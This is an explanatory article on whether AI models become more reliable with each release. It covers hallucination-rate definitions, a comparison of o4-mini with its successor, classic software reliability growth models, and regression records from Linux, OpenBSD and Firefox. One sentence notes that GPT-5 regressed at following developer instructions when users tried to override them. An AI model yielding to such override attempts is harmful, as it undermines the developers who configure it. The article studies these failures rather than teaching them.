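# Does AI reliability improve with every model release? Failure rates, regressions and how to forecast them

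## What it means for reliability to improve with every release

In engineering, reliability is a system's ability to work as required, without failing, for a stated period and under stated conditions. In artificial intelligence, the term applies to chatbots, coding assistants, and agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Developers replace the models in these products every few months, so users need to know whether they can expect each new model to fail less often than the one it replaces.

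Reliability can improve on average without improving with every release. Many people assume that each release is more reliable than the last, which is easy to do when models have improved so quickly at so many things. In *AI Hallucinations on the Decline*, Nielsen plotted 72 models' hallucination rates on one common test against their release dates. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The trend line fell by 3 percentage points a year and, when extended, reached zero in February 2027. Nielsen cautioned that a regression line does not really predict the future, least of all with data like these. Even if the line is right, a user of one of these models could not tell from it whether that model's successor hallucinates less.

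### Faults, failures and the mix of use

Engineers distinguish faults from failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 reference work by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. The underlying cause is a fault. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it, and even then the damage may never reach a user. Counting faults is therefore a poor way to learn how often a system fails, since a program with a thousand faults that nobody triggers is more reliable than one with a single fault that users trigger when they log in.

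The failure rate is the share of attempts in which the system does not do what its users required, or the number of such failures per unit of use. Calculating it requires knowing how much the system was used. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) make this point in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* about incidents reported in the news, such as the Air Canada chatbot that gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The story shows that the chatbot failed, but we can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many conversations it handled.

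A failure rate also depends on how a program is used. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, use the term "operational profile" for the inputs a program meets in operation and their relative frequencies. Suppose an assistant fails on 2% of letters and 20% of legal questions, and its successor fails on 1% of letters and 24% of legal questions. If an office's work is 90% letters and 10% legal questions, its failure rate falls from 3.8% to 3.3% with the new model. A law firm that uses the assistant equally for both sees its failure rate rise from 11% to 12.5%. Whether the new model is more reliable therefore depends on the user's mix of tasks.

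A release is a version of a model that a developer puts into use. Product names don't reliably distinguish releases. For example, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares two versions of one model, gpt-5-aug-15 and gpt-5-oct-3, whose labels are seven weeks apart. A generation is a larger step, such as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and may contain several releases. It is much safer to claim that each generation is better than the last than to claim that each release is.

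### Why accuracy is a different thing

Developers' announcements usually lead with accuracy, the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, quotes international definitions that distinguish accuracy from reliability. Accuracy is how close results come to the true values, while reliability is the ability to perform "as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions".

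*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes accuracy from reliability in statistical terms. Accuracy measures performance on a fixed set of questions, which may be very different from the questions users will ask. Reliability is the probability of completing a given number of future tasks, drawn from the operational profile, without a failure. If each task fails with probability p and the tasks are independent (as they roughly are when each one starts in a fresh session), the chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure is about 37%. Halving the failure rate to 0.5% raises that chance to about 61%.

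Two agents with the same accuracy can also fail in different ways. If each completes 80% of its tasks, one might always fail on the same fifth, so that its users can learn to do those tasks by hand, while the other fails at random. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give this difference as a reason to measure reliability separately from capability. They argue that better capability does not automatically bring better reliability, and they found across 15 models that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

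An accuracy score treats abstention, when a model declines to answer or says it does not know, the same as a confident falsehood. Pan and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, and consider it reliable behavior when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a person. Either convention can be reasonable, depending on whether a wrong guess is harmless, as in a quiz, or dangerous, as in a pharmacy.

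### One name, several hallucination rates

The treatment of abstentions is also what makes published hallucination rates so hard to compare. Three different fractions go by that name or something close to it, all with the number of wrong answers on top:

- wrong answers ÷ all questions
- wrong answers ÷ attempted questions
- wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly

The number of false answers divided by the number of all questions gives the chance that the model answers a question falsely. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) calls this fraction the "hallucination rate" and separately reports false answers as a fraction of attempted questions, which is the chance that an answer is false once the model has offered one. This second fraction is one minus "correct given attempted", a score that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language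 models* with SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of 4,326 short factual questions.

The remaining fraction comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper that describes the company's knowledge test, divides wrong answers by the sum of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of AI memory in healthcare, also uses the incorrect responses as its denominator. The result reflects how often a model makes up an answer when it does not have the right one, more than how much it knows. A model that gets 95 questions right out of 100 and guesses wrongly at the other five has a hallucination rate of 5% by either of the other fractions and 100% by this one.

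The choice can even reverse a ranking. Jackson and colleagues report an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 64% for Grok 4, against 16% and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Haiku hallucinates less often because it answers fewer questions, but these figures imply that it gave about 22 wrong answers for every 16 right ones. Among answers that were clearly right or wrong, about 58% of Haiku's were wrong, compared with about 50% of Grok 4's.

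For longer outputs, the failure rate also depends on the unit being counted. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the model, reports that the share of claims that were false was 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for its predecessor, GPT-4o, while the share of responses with at least one major false claim was 44% lower. Refusals also affect the choice of unit in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of coding models that recommend software packages that do not exist. A refusal names no packages, so it lowers the rate per response but is not counted in the rate per package mentioned. One model refused 31.51% of the time and another 1.27%, a large enough difference to distort any comparison per response.

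### o4-mini and its successor

OpenAI has published a pair of results that shows how far these measures can diverge. The system card names gpt-5-thinking-mini as the successor to the older small model o4-mini. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) sorts both models' SimpleQA answers into right, wrong and abstained, and the two other error rates can be calculated from these figures by division.

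| Share of SimpleQA questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong, out of those attempted | 75 ÷ 99 = 75.8% | 26 ÷ 48 = 54.2% |
| Wrong, out of those not answered correctly | 75 ÷ 76 = 98.7% | 26 ÷ 78 = 33.3% |

The older model is slightly more accurate, but the newer one has a lower error rate on every measure. The newer model's error rate is about a third of the older model's over all questions or over questions not answered correctly, but only about 29% lower over attempted questions. The largest change was the newer model's greater willingness to say "I don't know". The older model almost never did so, which OpenAI attributes to training and tests that reward guessing.

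Which model is more reliable depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Wei and colleagues suggest a scheme in which a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses p points. Per hundred questions, o4-mini scores 24 − 75p and its successor scores 22 − 26p. The older model comes out ahead only if p is below 2/49, or about 0.04, which would mean treating a wrong answer as almost harmless.

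This pair is atypical. OpenAI's larger models of the same two generations, o3 and gpt-5-thinking, changed much less on the same test. Accuracy rose from 54% to 55%, and the share of all questions answered incorrectly fell from 46% to 40%.

### How strong is the claim?

"Every release is more reliable than the last" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them without noticing.

In its weakest sense, the claim is that the overall failure rate never rises from one release to the next, given a fixed operational profile and a fixed definition of failure. These conditions matter because scores can change even when the models don't. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its test in October 2026, most models' scores dropped. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) attributes the drop to the new question set, not to a decline in the models.

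A stricter reading requires that no kind of failure becomes more common with any release, whether false claims, unsafe outputs or ignored instructions. GPT-5 did not meet this standard at launch. Its gpt-5-main model made fewer false claims than GPT-4o but did worse, by a statistically significant margin, at avoiding threatening hate content. OpenAI also noted regressions in how well the model followed a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them.

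On the strictest reading, reliability improves with every release only if every task that worked in the old release still works in the new one. An average failure rate cannot establish this. Suppose the old model fails on 100 tasks out of 1,000 and the new one on 80. The developer may have fixed 20 tasks and broken none, or fixed 60 and broken 40. The average is the same in both cases, but the second is much worse for anyone who had built a product on one of the 40 broken tasks. Researchers count such breakages as negative flips, which are test items that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

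If the task-by-task claim holds, and failure means not getting the right result, then the average claim holds too. But the measure-by-measure claim does not follow. If a model used to abstain on hard questions and now answers them wrongly, its hallucination rate has gone up, even though it still gets right every question it got right before.

The task-by-task claim is false for the step from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini. Accuracy fell, so the new model must have answered wrongly or left unanswered some questions that the old model got right. The average claim is true if only false answers count as failures, since the failure rate then fell from 75% to 26%, but false if abstentions also count, since the rate then rose from 76% to 78%.

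Most of the optimistic evidence supports only a weaker claim than any of these, which is that failure rates tend to fall over several releases, with reversals along the way. For example, six invented releases might have the following failure rates.

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 20% | 15% | 17% | 11% | 12% | 8% |

The failure rate falls by more than half, and a straight line fitted to the series drops by about 2 points per release. Yet two of the five updates raised the rate. The five changes (−5, +2, −6, +1, −4) add up to a fall of 12 points, but the rate can fall overall even when some updates raise it. A user deciding whether to move from release 2 to release 3 would get a failure rate 2 points higher by switching, despite the downward trend.

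Reversals like these are also easy to miss for a company that skips releases. If it upgraded only at every second release, it would have seen the failure rate fall each time, either from 20% to 17% to 12% or from 15% to 11% to 8%.

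## Reliability growth models and why they predict falling failure rates

Engineers had good reason to expect failure rates to fall long before anyone applied the idea to AI. When a machine fails in testing, they look for the cause, repair it and test again, and after enough rounds the machine usually fails less often. A reliability growth model is a statistical model of how the failure rate changes as engineers find and repair faults. The classic models predict a smooth decline, but their assumptions fit repairing one version much better than replacing it with another.

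### Duane's learning curve

Reliability growth modeling began with Duane, an engineer at General Electric. His *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring* (1964) compared several complex mechanical and electromechanical systems and found that their reliability had improved at remarkably similar rates during development. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review of how the US military tests new equipment, the cumulative number of failures rose roughly in a straight line against test time when both were plotted on logarithmic scales. The number of failures by time T was about μT^β, where μ sets the scale and β is the slope of the line.

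Crow turned this observation into a probability model in 1974. Failures arrive at random, with a failure intensity (the expected number of failures per unit of operating time at a given moment) of

λ(T) = μβT^(β−1)

This is the derivative of μT^β. If β is below 1, the intensity falls as testing goes on. If β is 1, it stays constant, and if β is above 1, it rises and the system is getting worse. With β = 0.5, each doubling of test time cuts the intensity by about 29%, so a drop that takes 100 more hours of testing at hour 100 takes 1,000 more at hour 1,000.

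Duane's curve describes what happened to some machines while people were repairing them. It doesn't explain why β should be below 1, and a team that repaired nothing would have no reason to expect that.

### From a stock of faults to a falling curve

In 1972, Jelinski and Moranda explained why failure rates would fall, using one of the earliest software reliability models. Littlewood and Sofer set out its assumptions in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*. A program starts with N faults, each of which causes failures at random at the same rate, φ, independently of the others. Whenever the program fails, programmers immediately repair the fault responsible.

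The rates of independent random sources add up, so the program initially fails at a rate of Nφ. After one repair there are N − 1 faults left and the rate is (N − 1)φ. After i − 1 repairs, the rate at which the program approaches its i-th failure is

λᵢ = (N − i + 1)φ

which is simply φ times the number of faults remaining. Every repair lowers the rate by the same amount, until the Nth repair brings it to zero.

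Suppose a program has 100 faults and each causes 0.001 failures per hour. The program then fails 0.1 times per hour, or once every 10 hours on average. Fixing 50 of the faults brings the rate down to 0.05 per hour. When only one fault remains, it takes 1,000 hours on average to cause a failure.

To express the same decline in hours instead of repairs, consider a single fault. The chance that it has caused no failure by time t is e^(−φt), so the expected number of faults left is Ne^(−φt) and the expected failure intensity is

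λ(t) = Nφe^(−φt)

In the example, the intensity halves every 693 hours.

Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, modeled failures as a Poisson process, in which they arrive independently at a rate that changes over time. Their intensity function is

λ(t) = abe^(−bt)

where a is the expected total number of failures and b is the rate at which each fault comes to light. This is the same curve with different letters. Pai (2002), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models*, explains that the difference lies in the number of faults, which is fixed in Jelinski and Moranda's model and only an expected value in Goel and Okumoto's. Both models assume immediate and perfect repair.

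Musa's basic model has the same shape, but measures time by the processor time spent running the program, since an idle program can't fail. In an example from Musa and Ackerman, testers had seen 98 failures in 11.03 hours of processor time. The fitted curve put the eventual total at 105 failures and the current failure rate at 0.85 per hour, down from 12.97 at the start. For AI, *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) suggests counting calls to the algorithm instead of hours.

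### Faults of different sizes

Assuming that every fault causes failures equally often makes the algebra easy, but it isn't very plausible. A fault in the login screen will cause far more failures than one in a report that somebody prints once a year. If users trigger some faults much more often than others, programmers will tend to find those first, and the early repairs will reduce the failure rate the most.

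Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, proposed a model that allows for this. The intensity falls by a constant percentage with each failure and repair, where Jelinski and Moranda's falls by a constant amount. If μ is the expected number of failures so far, then λ = λ₀e^(−θμ), where λ₀ is the initial intensity and θ controls how quickly it drops. Because λ is also the rate at which μ grows, solving for time gives

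μ(t) = (1/θ) ln(λ₀θt + 1)

λ(t) = λ₀ / (λ₀θt + 1)

The two kinds of curve predict similar failure rates at first but very different ones later. In the table below, both start at 0.1 failures per hour and initially fall at the same speed (N = 100 and φ = 0.001 in one, λ₀ = 0.1 and θ = 0.01 in the other).

| Hours of use | Jelinski–Moranda or Goel–Okumoto | Musa–Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
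| 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.050 |
| 5,000 | 0.0007 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 0.000005 | 0.009 |

According to the middle column, the program will have practically no more failures after 10,000 hours. On the Musa–Okumoto curve, it will have failed about 240 times by then and will still be failing about once every 110 hours.

Littlewood and Sofer's evidence suggests that some faults add more to the failure rate than others. When they applied the Jelinski–Moranda model to failure records that Musa had collected, its predictions were too optimistic on almost every data set. For one program, the best estimate of N, the total number of faults, was 25 after the 25th failure, which would mean that none remained. The program failed again, the estimate rose to 26, and this pattern continued until the 38th failure. Littlewood and Sofer attribute the optimism to the model's assumption that all faults are equal. If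 early repairs reduce the failure rate more than later ones, the true rate flattens out, and a straight line fitted to its steep early part predicts later rates that are too low.

### What makes the curves fall

The models are more alike than their formulas suggest. Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, derived nearly all of them from one assumption, that each fault i causes failures independently at its own rate λᵢ until somebody removes it. The expected intensity is then the sum, over all faults, of

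λᵢe^(−λᵢt)

Every term in the sum shrinks with time, so the total shrinks too, whatever the individual rates are. Equal rates give the Jelinski–Moranda curve, while other patterns give the Musa–Okumoto curve and the version of Crow's curve in which the failure rate falls. Miller suggested treating the whole family as one model.

Miller also proved that if use is random and doesn't change in character over time, and if programmers repair faults immediately and perfectly, the failure intensity must be completely monotone (restated in Miller 1991, *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability*). This means that it never rises, its decline never speeds up, and its higher derivatives keep alternating in sign. Conversely, virtually any completely monotone curve could come from some collection of faults.

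The predicted decline therefore follows from the models' assumptions, and a good fit to past data doesn't show that the next change will be an improvement. The Jelinski–Moranda model can't represent a program that is getting worse. According to Littlewood and Sofer, its estimate of the number of faults goes to infinity when the gaps between failures show no upward trend. In one of Musa's data sets, the estimate stayed infinite for the first 150 failures. Littlewood and Sofer also cite trend tests that found reliability growth in only a few of Musa's 17 data sets, although a trend test can miss real growth in a short or noisy record.

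For the purpose of forecasting releases, the premises behind the falling curve are these:

- The program starts with a finite stock of faults.
- Each repair removes a fault and adds none.
- The operational profile (the mix of use) stays the same.
- Nobody adds new features.

The assumption of a finite stock of faults matters least. Miller's derivation allows for infinitely many faults, provided that their rates add up to a finite number, which is possible if most of them are extremely rare. The Musa–Okumoto model also sets no limit on the total number of failures, and its failure rate still falls forever. If the stock is infinite, users can still expect the program to become more reliable, but never free of faults.

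### When repairs go wrong

Real repairs are often imperfect, and models of "imperfect debugging" allow for this. The simplest kind of bad repair leaves the original fault in place. Yim (2025), in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models*, gives a formula from Goel and Okumoto for the failure rate after i − 1 attempted repairs:

[K − p(i − 1)]λ

Here K is the initial number of faults and λ is the rate of each one. Yim describes p as the probability of imperfect debugging, but the formula only makes sense if p is the probability that a repair succeeds. Under Yim's definition, a team whose repairs never went wrong (p = 0) would never improve its program. With p = 1, the formula reduces to Jelinski and Moranda's.

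Failed repairs of this kind leave the failure rate unchanged, so they slow its decline without reversing it. If 90% of repairs succeed, 50 attempts on the 100-fault program remove 45 faults on average, and the failure rate falls to 0.055 instead of 0.05.

The failure rate can rise only if a repair adds a new fault. As an invented example, suppose each repair has a 0.1 probability of leaving the old fault in place and, independently, a 0.2 probability of adding a new, equally active one. Each repair then has four possible outcomes.

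| Old fault | New fault | Probability | Change in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gone | None | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | −1 |
| Gone | One | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0 |
| Still there | None | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0 |
| Still there | One | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | +1 |

Each repair changes the number of faults in the program by an average of −0.72 + 0.02 = −0.70. But 2% of repairs increase the number, and another 26% leave it unchanged.

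Suppose a developer bundles 50 of these repairs into one update. The chance that at least one of them raises the number of faults is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. But the update removes 35 faults on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so it will almost certainly lower the overall failure rate. It will also add about 10 new faults, each of which can break something that worked before, so the update can be an improvement on average and still fail the task-by-task test.

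Because the curve shows an average, it can also fall smoothly when individual repairs make the software worse. Musa's basic model includes a constant, which Pai calls the fault reduction factor, to allow for the removal of less than one fault per failure on average. With a factor of 0.7, the expected intensity in the example is 0.1e^(−0.0007t), which halves every 990 hours instead of every 693 but still falls throughout.

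A correct repair can also make things worse. In these models, faults don't interact, but Miller reports NASA experiments in which a program with two faults failed more often than the two faults' separate rates would suggest. The opposite could also happen. If one fault stops the program before it reaches another, removing the first exposes users to the second.

### Littlewood and Verrall's uncertain repairs

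Littlewood and Verrall (1973), in *A Bayesian Reliability Growth Model for Computer Software*, used only the times between failures and a rule for how a programmer's repair changes the failure rate, without counting faults.

After each repair, the new failure rate is a random draw from a gamma distribution, a family of distributions over positive numbers. Its average is α/ψ(i), where α controls how widely the draws scatter and ψ(i) is a function of the number of failures so far. If programmers tend to improve the program, ψ(i) increases with i and the average rate falls. *Bayesian Inference for Littlewood-Verrall Reliability Model* expresses this as an inequality:

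P(λᵢ ≤ λ) ≥ P(λᵢ₋₁ ≤ λ)

For any threshold λ, the rate is at least as likely to be below λ after the repair as before, but the new rate can still be higher than the old one. If α = 1 and a repair increases ψ from 1,000 to 1,100, the average rate falls from 0.001 to about 0.00091 per hour, but the new draw still has a 1,000/2,100 probability, or about 48%, of being higher than the old one. With α = 100, the draws are much less scattered, but the same 10% increase in ψ still leaves a probability of about 25%.

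The model is Bayesian, so part of its randomness represents the analyst's uncertainty about the true failure rate, and these percentages shouldn't be read as measurements of how often programmers make the software less reliable. The model still describes repairs more realistically than one in which every fix lowers the failure rate, because nobody knows in advance whether a fix will remove a large fault, remove a trivial one, or introduce another.

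The estimate also changes between failures. After t hours without one, it is α/(t + ψ(i)). With α = 1 and ψ = 1,000, going 1,000 hours without a failure halves the estimated rate from 0.001 to 0.0005. If the program then fails and a repair raises ψ to 1,100, the estimate rises to 0.00091, because the failure is evidence of a higher rate and a routine repair doesn't fully offset it. If ψ(i) decreases with i, the model describes a program that is becoming less reliable, so Littlewood and Sofer suggest it for data that might show decay.

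### Same program, different use

A failure rate can also rise when the program hasn't changed. In the earlier example, 50 perfect repairs leave 50 faults and a rate of 0.05 failures per hour. If the users' work then changes so that they trigger each remaining fault twice as often, the rate returns to 0.1, its level before the repairs.

The National Research Council gives the example of engineers who test a physical system at low temperatures, fix the problems that appear, and then find that it fails more often at high temperatures. The system has fewer defects than before and is more reliable at low temperatures, but the engineers had learned little about how it would perform at high ones. Moving a product from the laboratory to the field, or changing another system it connects to, can produce the same apparent decline.

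This makes it risky to extend a growth curve from a developer's tests to a customer's use. A software researcher's blog post, *Call graph neighbourhood and fault prediction* (Shape of Code, 2026), argues that reliable fault prediction is almost impossible because it is so hard to find out how many people use a program and what they do with it.

### New features and the sawtooth

A new release usually adds features as well as repairs, and these features bring new faults that no user has had a chance to find. Suppose the developer of the 100-fault program follows its 50 perfect repairs with a release that adds 30 equally active faults. The program now has 80 faults and fails 0.08 times per hour.

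Whether this release is an improvement depends on whether it is compared with the previous release at launch or after repairs. The developer can truthfully announce that it fails 20% less often than the previous release did at launch. But a customer who had installed every repair had only 0.05 failures per hour before upgrading, and now has 0.08, an increase of 60%.

If the developer keeps working this way, the failure rate falls gradually as programmers repair each release, then jumps when the next one arrives. In the table below, a release comes every 693 hours of use, long enough for perfect repairs to remove half of the faults on average. Each release after the first adds 30 new faults.

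| Release | Failures per hour at launch | Failures per hour just before the next release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.070 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 0.065 | 0.033 |
| Long run | 0.060 | 0.030 |

In both columns, every release is better than the one before. But a customer who upgrades goes from the last figure in one row to the first figure in the next, which is worse every time. The same process produces both the trend and the reversals, and neither is a sign that something unusual has gone wrong.

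The sawtooth levels off above zero, where programmers remove as many faults between releases as each release adds. If a release adds A faults and a fraction s of all faults survives until the next one, the long-run number at launch is A/(1 − s), which here is 30/0.5 = 60. With the faulty repairs described earlier, about 62% of faults survive each interval, and the long-run number rises to 78.

A program that starts with fewer faults than this will accumulate more with each release. If it had 40 faults at its first launch, it would have 50 at the second and 55 at the third, even if its programmers repaired every fault they found. Regularly adding features can therefore reduce the reliability of a mature program with few faults more than that of a young program with many.

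Even the failure rates at launch may not fall steadily, because no developer adds exactly 30 faults with every release. If the third release added 50, it would launch at 0.09 failures per hour, up from 0.08 for the second.

The National Research Council describes the same effect in military equipment. When developers add software modules in stages, a more advanced configuration can test as less reliable than the previous one, mainly because the new module adds more unreliability than the latest repairs remove. Yim argues that growth models suit software whose total number of defects is fixed once formal testing begins, and that they fit badly when developers update a product daily or weekly. In seven years of records from a large machine learning service, Yim found periods in which monthly outages increased, decreased and held steady, with the clearest improvement after about 40 months. Operational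 mistakes can also cause outages, so the record doesn't measure software faults alone, but it looks much more like a series of uneven rises and falls than like Goel and Okumoto's curve.

Engineers have often used growth models within these limits. *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, a reference page from the reliability software company ReliaSoft, explains that Crow's model is for tracking reliability within a test phase, not across phases. At the computer maker Tandem, Wood applied growth models to system test data from several releases to judge whether software was ready to ship. Used this way, a model can estimate how quickly repairs are reducing the current version's failure rate. It can't predict how many faults the next version will add, so a forecaster also needs a record of what earlier updates broke.

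## How often software updates make things worse

The best records of what updates break come from operating systems, because their developers log every change and their users soon complain when something stops working. Researchers have used these records to estimate how often a repair goes wrong. Estimating how often a whole release is worse than the one before is harder, since nobody knows how many faults either contains.

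### Faulty repairs

Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, sampled repairs of faults found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system developed over 12 years. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the repairs were incorrect and affected users. Concurrency faults, which involve operations that run at the same time, were the hardest to repair correctly, with 39% of repairs incorrect. The study found that the programmers and reviewers responsible for incorrect repairs usually didn't know the code well enough. For 27% of the incorrect repairs, the programmer had never worked on the files involved.

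Wu (2025), in *Hardening the Fuzzing Ecosystem Through Automated Seed Generation*, gives a more recent and much lower estimate, that about 6% of patches to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, are incorrect. The difference doesn't show that programmers have become more careful, because Yin and colleagues looked only at repairs to software already in use, while Wu's figure covers kernel patches in general. Both figures leave out mistakes that nobody has noticed. *Mitigating Security Risks in Linux with KLAUS* (2023) describes a tool for finding such mistakes, which its developers designed after analyzing 182 incorrect kernel patches by hand. The tool found 30 more incorrect patches, some of which could have given attackers extra privileges on Android and Ubuntu systems.

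Some incorrect repairs leave the old fault in place but break nothing new, so the share of repairs that break something new is lower than the share that are incorrect.

### Regressions in Linux

*An Empirical Study of Fault Triggers in the Linux Operating System* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) examined 5,741 closed bug reports from 2002 to 2016. Almost a quarter were about something other than bugs, such as missing features or documentation. Of the 4,035 bugs that could be classified, half were regressions, meaning that something that used to work had broken. Google's Chromium browser project has a similar share, 51.1%.

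More than half of the Linux regressions came from changes to features, including tidying up old code. About a third came from fixes, so roughly one in six of all the classified bugs was caused by an attempt to fix something else. The share of bugs that were regressions rose over the years before leveling off at about 50%. This doesn't mean that updates were breaking more things, because the share can also rise when other kinds of bugs become rarer. Users may also be more likely to report losing a feature they relied on than a new feature that never worked.

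*An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) linked 1,579 regressions to the code changes that caused or repaired them. Of the 1,542 changes that repaired a regression, 60 (3.9%) also caused another one. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers found both a cause and a repair for only 1,128 of the regressions.

These 60 changes produced 100 overlapping chains of regressions, each regression caused by the repair for the one before. One chain began when a developer tried to fix how Linux set up a memory table for Intel graphics chips, and some machines started to crash. The repair for the crashes got the table's size wrong on a different chipset, and the repair for that caused another regression. Daniel Vetter, the main developer of the graphics driver, wrote that he wanted to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a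 regression fix". The chain took 290 days to sort out.

About 86% of the bugs in these chains were in drivers, power management and other code that deals directly with hardware. Developers can't test a fix on every machine that runs Linux, so a change that works in testing can fail on other hardware. In 68 of the 100 chains, the regressions appeared in different major versions, so a user who upgraded to escape one regression could run into the next.

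### When a repair isn't worth installing

A fix with even a small chance of breaking something can do more harm than good if the original fault rarely caused trouble. Adams, a researcher at IBM, studied nine of the company's products in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984) and found that about a third of their faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of use, on average. A small minority of faults caused most of the failures customers experienced.

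IBM's customers had to decide whether to install repairs for faults that only other customers had encountered. Adams concluded that once a product had been in use for a while, customers would often do better not to install them.

Removing a fault that causes one failure in 5,000 years prevents 0.0002 failures per year. Suppose the repair has a 6% chance of adding a new fault that would cause one failure every 300 years. The expected harm is 0.06 ÷ 300, or 0.0002 failures per year, which cancels the benefit. If the new fault would cause failures more often than once every 300 years, the repair makes the system less reliable on average.

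The result is very different for a fault that causes one failure a year. With the same 6% risk, the repair is worth installing unless the new fault would cause about 17 or more failures a year. Later repairs tend to fix rarer faults, so they remove less risk, while the chance of a mistake may be no lower. Repairs alone can therefore make a mature program less reliable.

### Fifteen versions of OpenBSD

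Faulty repairs don't necessarily make a release worse overall. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), examined this in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security. They traced 140 vulnerabilities (faults an attacker could exploit), reported over 7.5 years and fifteen versions, back to the versions that introduced them.

Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 (62%) were present in the first version studied. Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study period to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability growth models on the reports, and one of them, Musa's logarithmic model, fitted acceptably. It implied that the rate of new reports had fallen by about half and people had found roughly two-thirds of the original vulnerabilities.

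This is good evidence that a program can become more secure with age, but the improvement was slow. People took more than two and a half years to find half of the old vulnerabilities reported during the study. OpenBSD was also a favorable case. Ozment and Schechter chose it partly because an earlier study by Rescorla had found no convincing decline in vulnerability reports for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0.

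The falling reports also cover only vulnerabilities that were there at the start, and someone who upgraded got the new ones as well. The table below shows how many vulnerabilities each of the first seven versions contained, worked out from Ozment and Schechter's counts of when vulnerabilities appeared and disappeared. All seven versions had been out for at least four years when the study ended.

| Version | New vulnerabilities | Total at launch | Total just before the next version |
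|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | | 87 | 82 |
| 2.4 | 14 | 96 | 85 |
| 2.5 | 6 | 91 | 84 |
| 2.6 | 9 | 93 | 87 |
| 2.7 | 7 | 94 | 72 |
| 2.8 | 0 | 72 | 56 |
| 2.9 | 4 | 60 | 54 |

These real data show the same sawtooth as the growth models. Three of the six updates (versions 2.4, 2.6 and 2.7) launched with more vulnerabilities in total than the previous version had at its own launch. A user who had installed every repair before upgrading would have had more vulnerabilities after five of the six.

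Over all 14 updates, the total number of vulnerabilities at launch still rose only three times, and by version 3.7 it was down to 4. But most of the last part of that decline isn't real, because the study counted only vulnerabilities found by November 2005, and people had had just a few months to find the ones in version 3.7.

New features account for part of the largest increase. Version 2.4 added the encryption library OpenSSL and a program for exchanging encryption keys, which together contained five of the version's 14 new vulnerabilities. Ozment and Schechter suggest that more people look for vulnerabilities in code like this, which may be part of the reason it seems worse than other code.

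### OpenBSD and Firefox up to 2020

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and 263 vulnerabilities. They also collected 1,630 vulnerabilities in the web browser Firefox from 2011 to 2020. For each release, they divided the number of vulnerabilities by the number of lines of code.

In OpenBSD, this density fell with almost every release. It rose slightly only in version 5.6, partly because the new code contained nine vulnerabilities. Firefox followed a similar pattern, although its density was almost ten times as high. In both programs, however, the density in new code rose and fell unpredictably. The overall improvement came from repairing old code, and Shi and colleagues conclude that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

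Shi and colleagues found only one increase in 22 years, while the older data contain three in the first two. One possible reason is that they dated vulnerabilities automatically, whereas Ozment and Schechter inspected the code by hand. Dividing the number of vulnerabilities by the amount of code also makes increases less likely. If a program has 100 vulnerabilities in 10 million lines and an update adds 10 more in 2 million new lines, the density falls from 10 per million lines to about 9.2, even though an attacker now has 110 vulnerabilities to choose from instead of 100.

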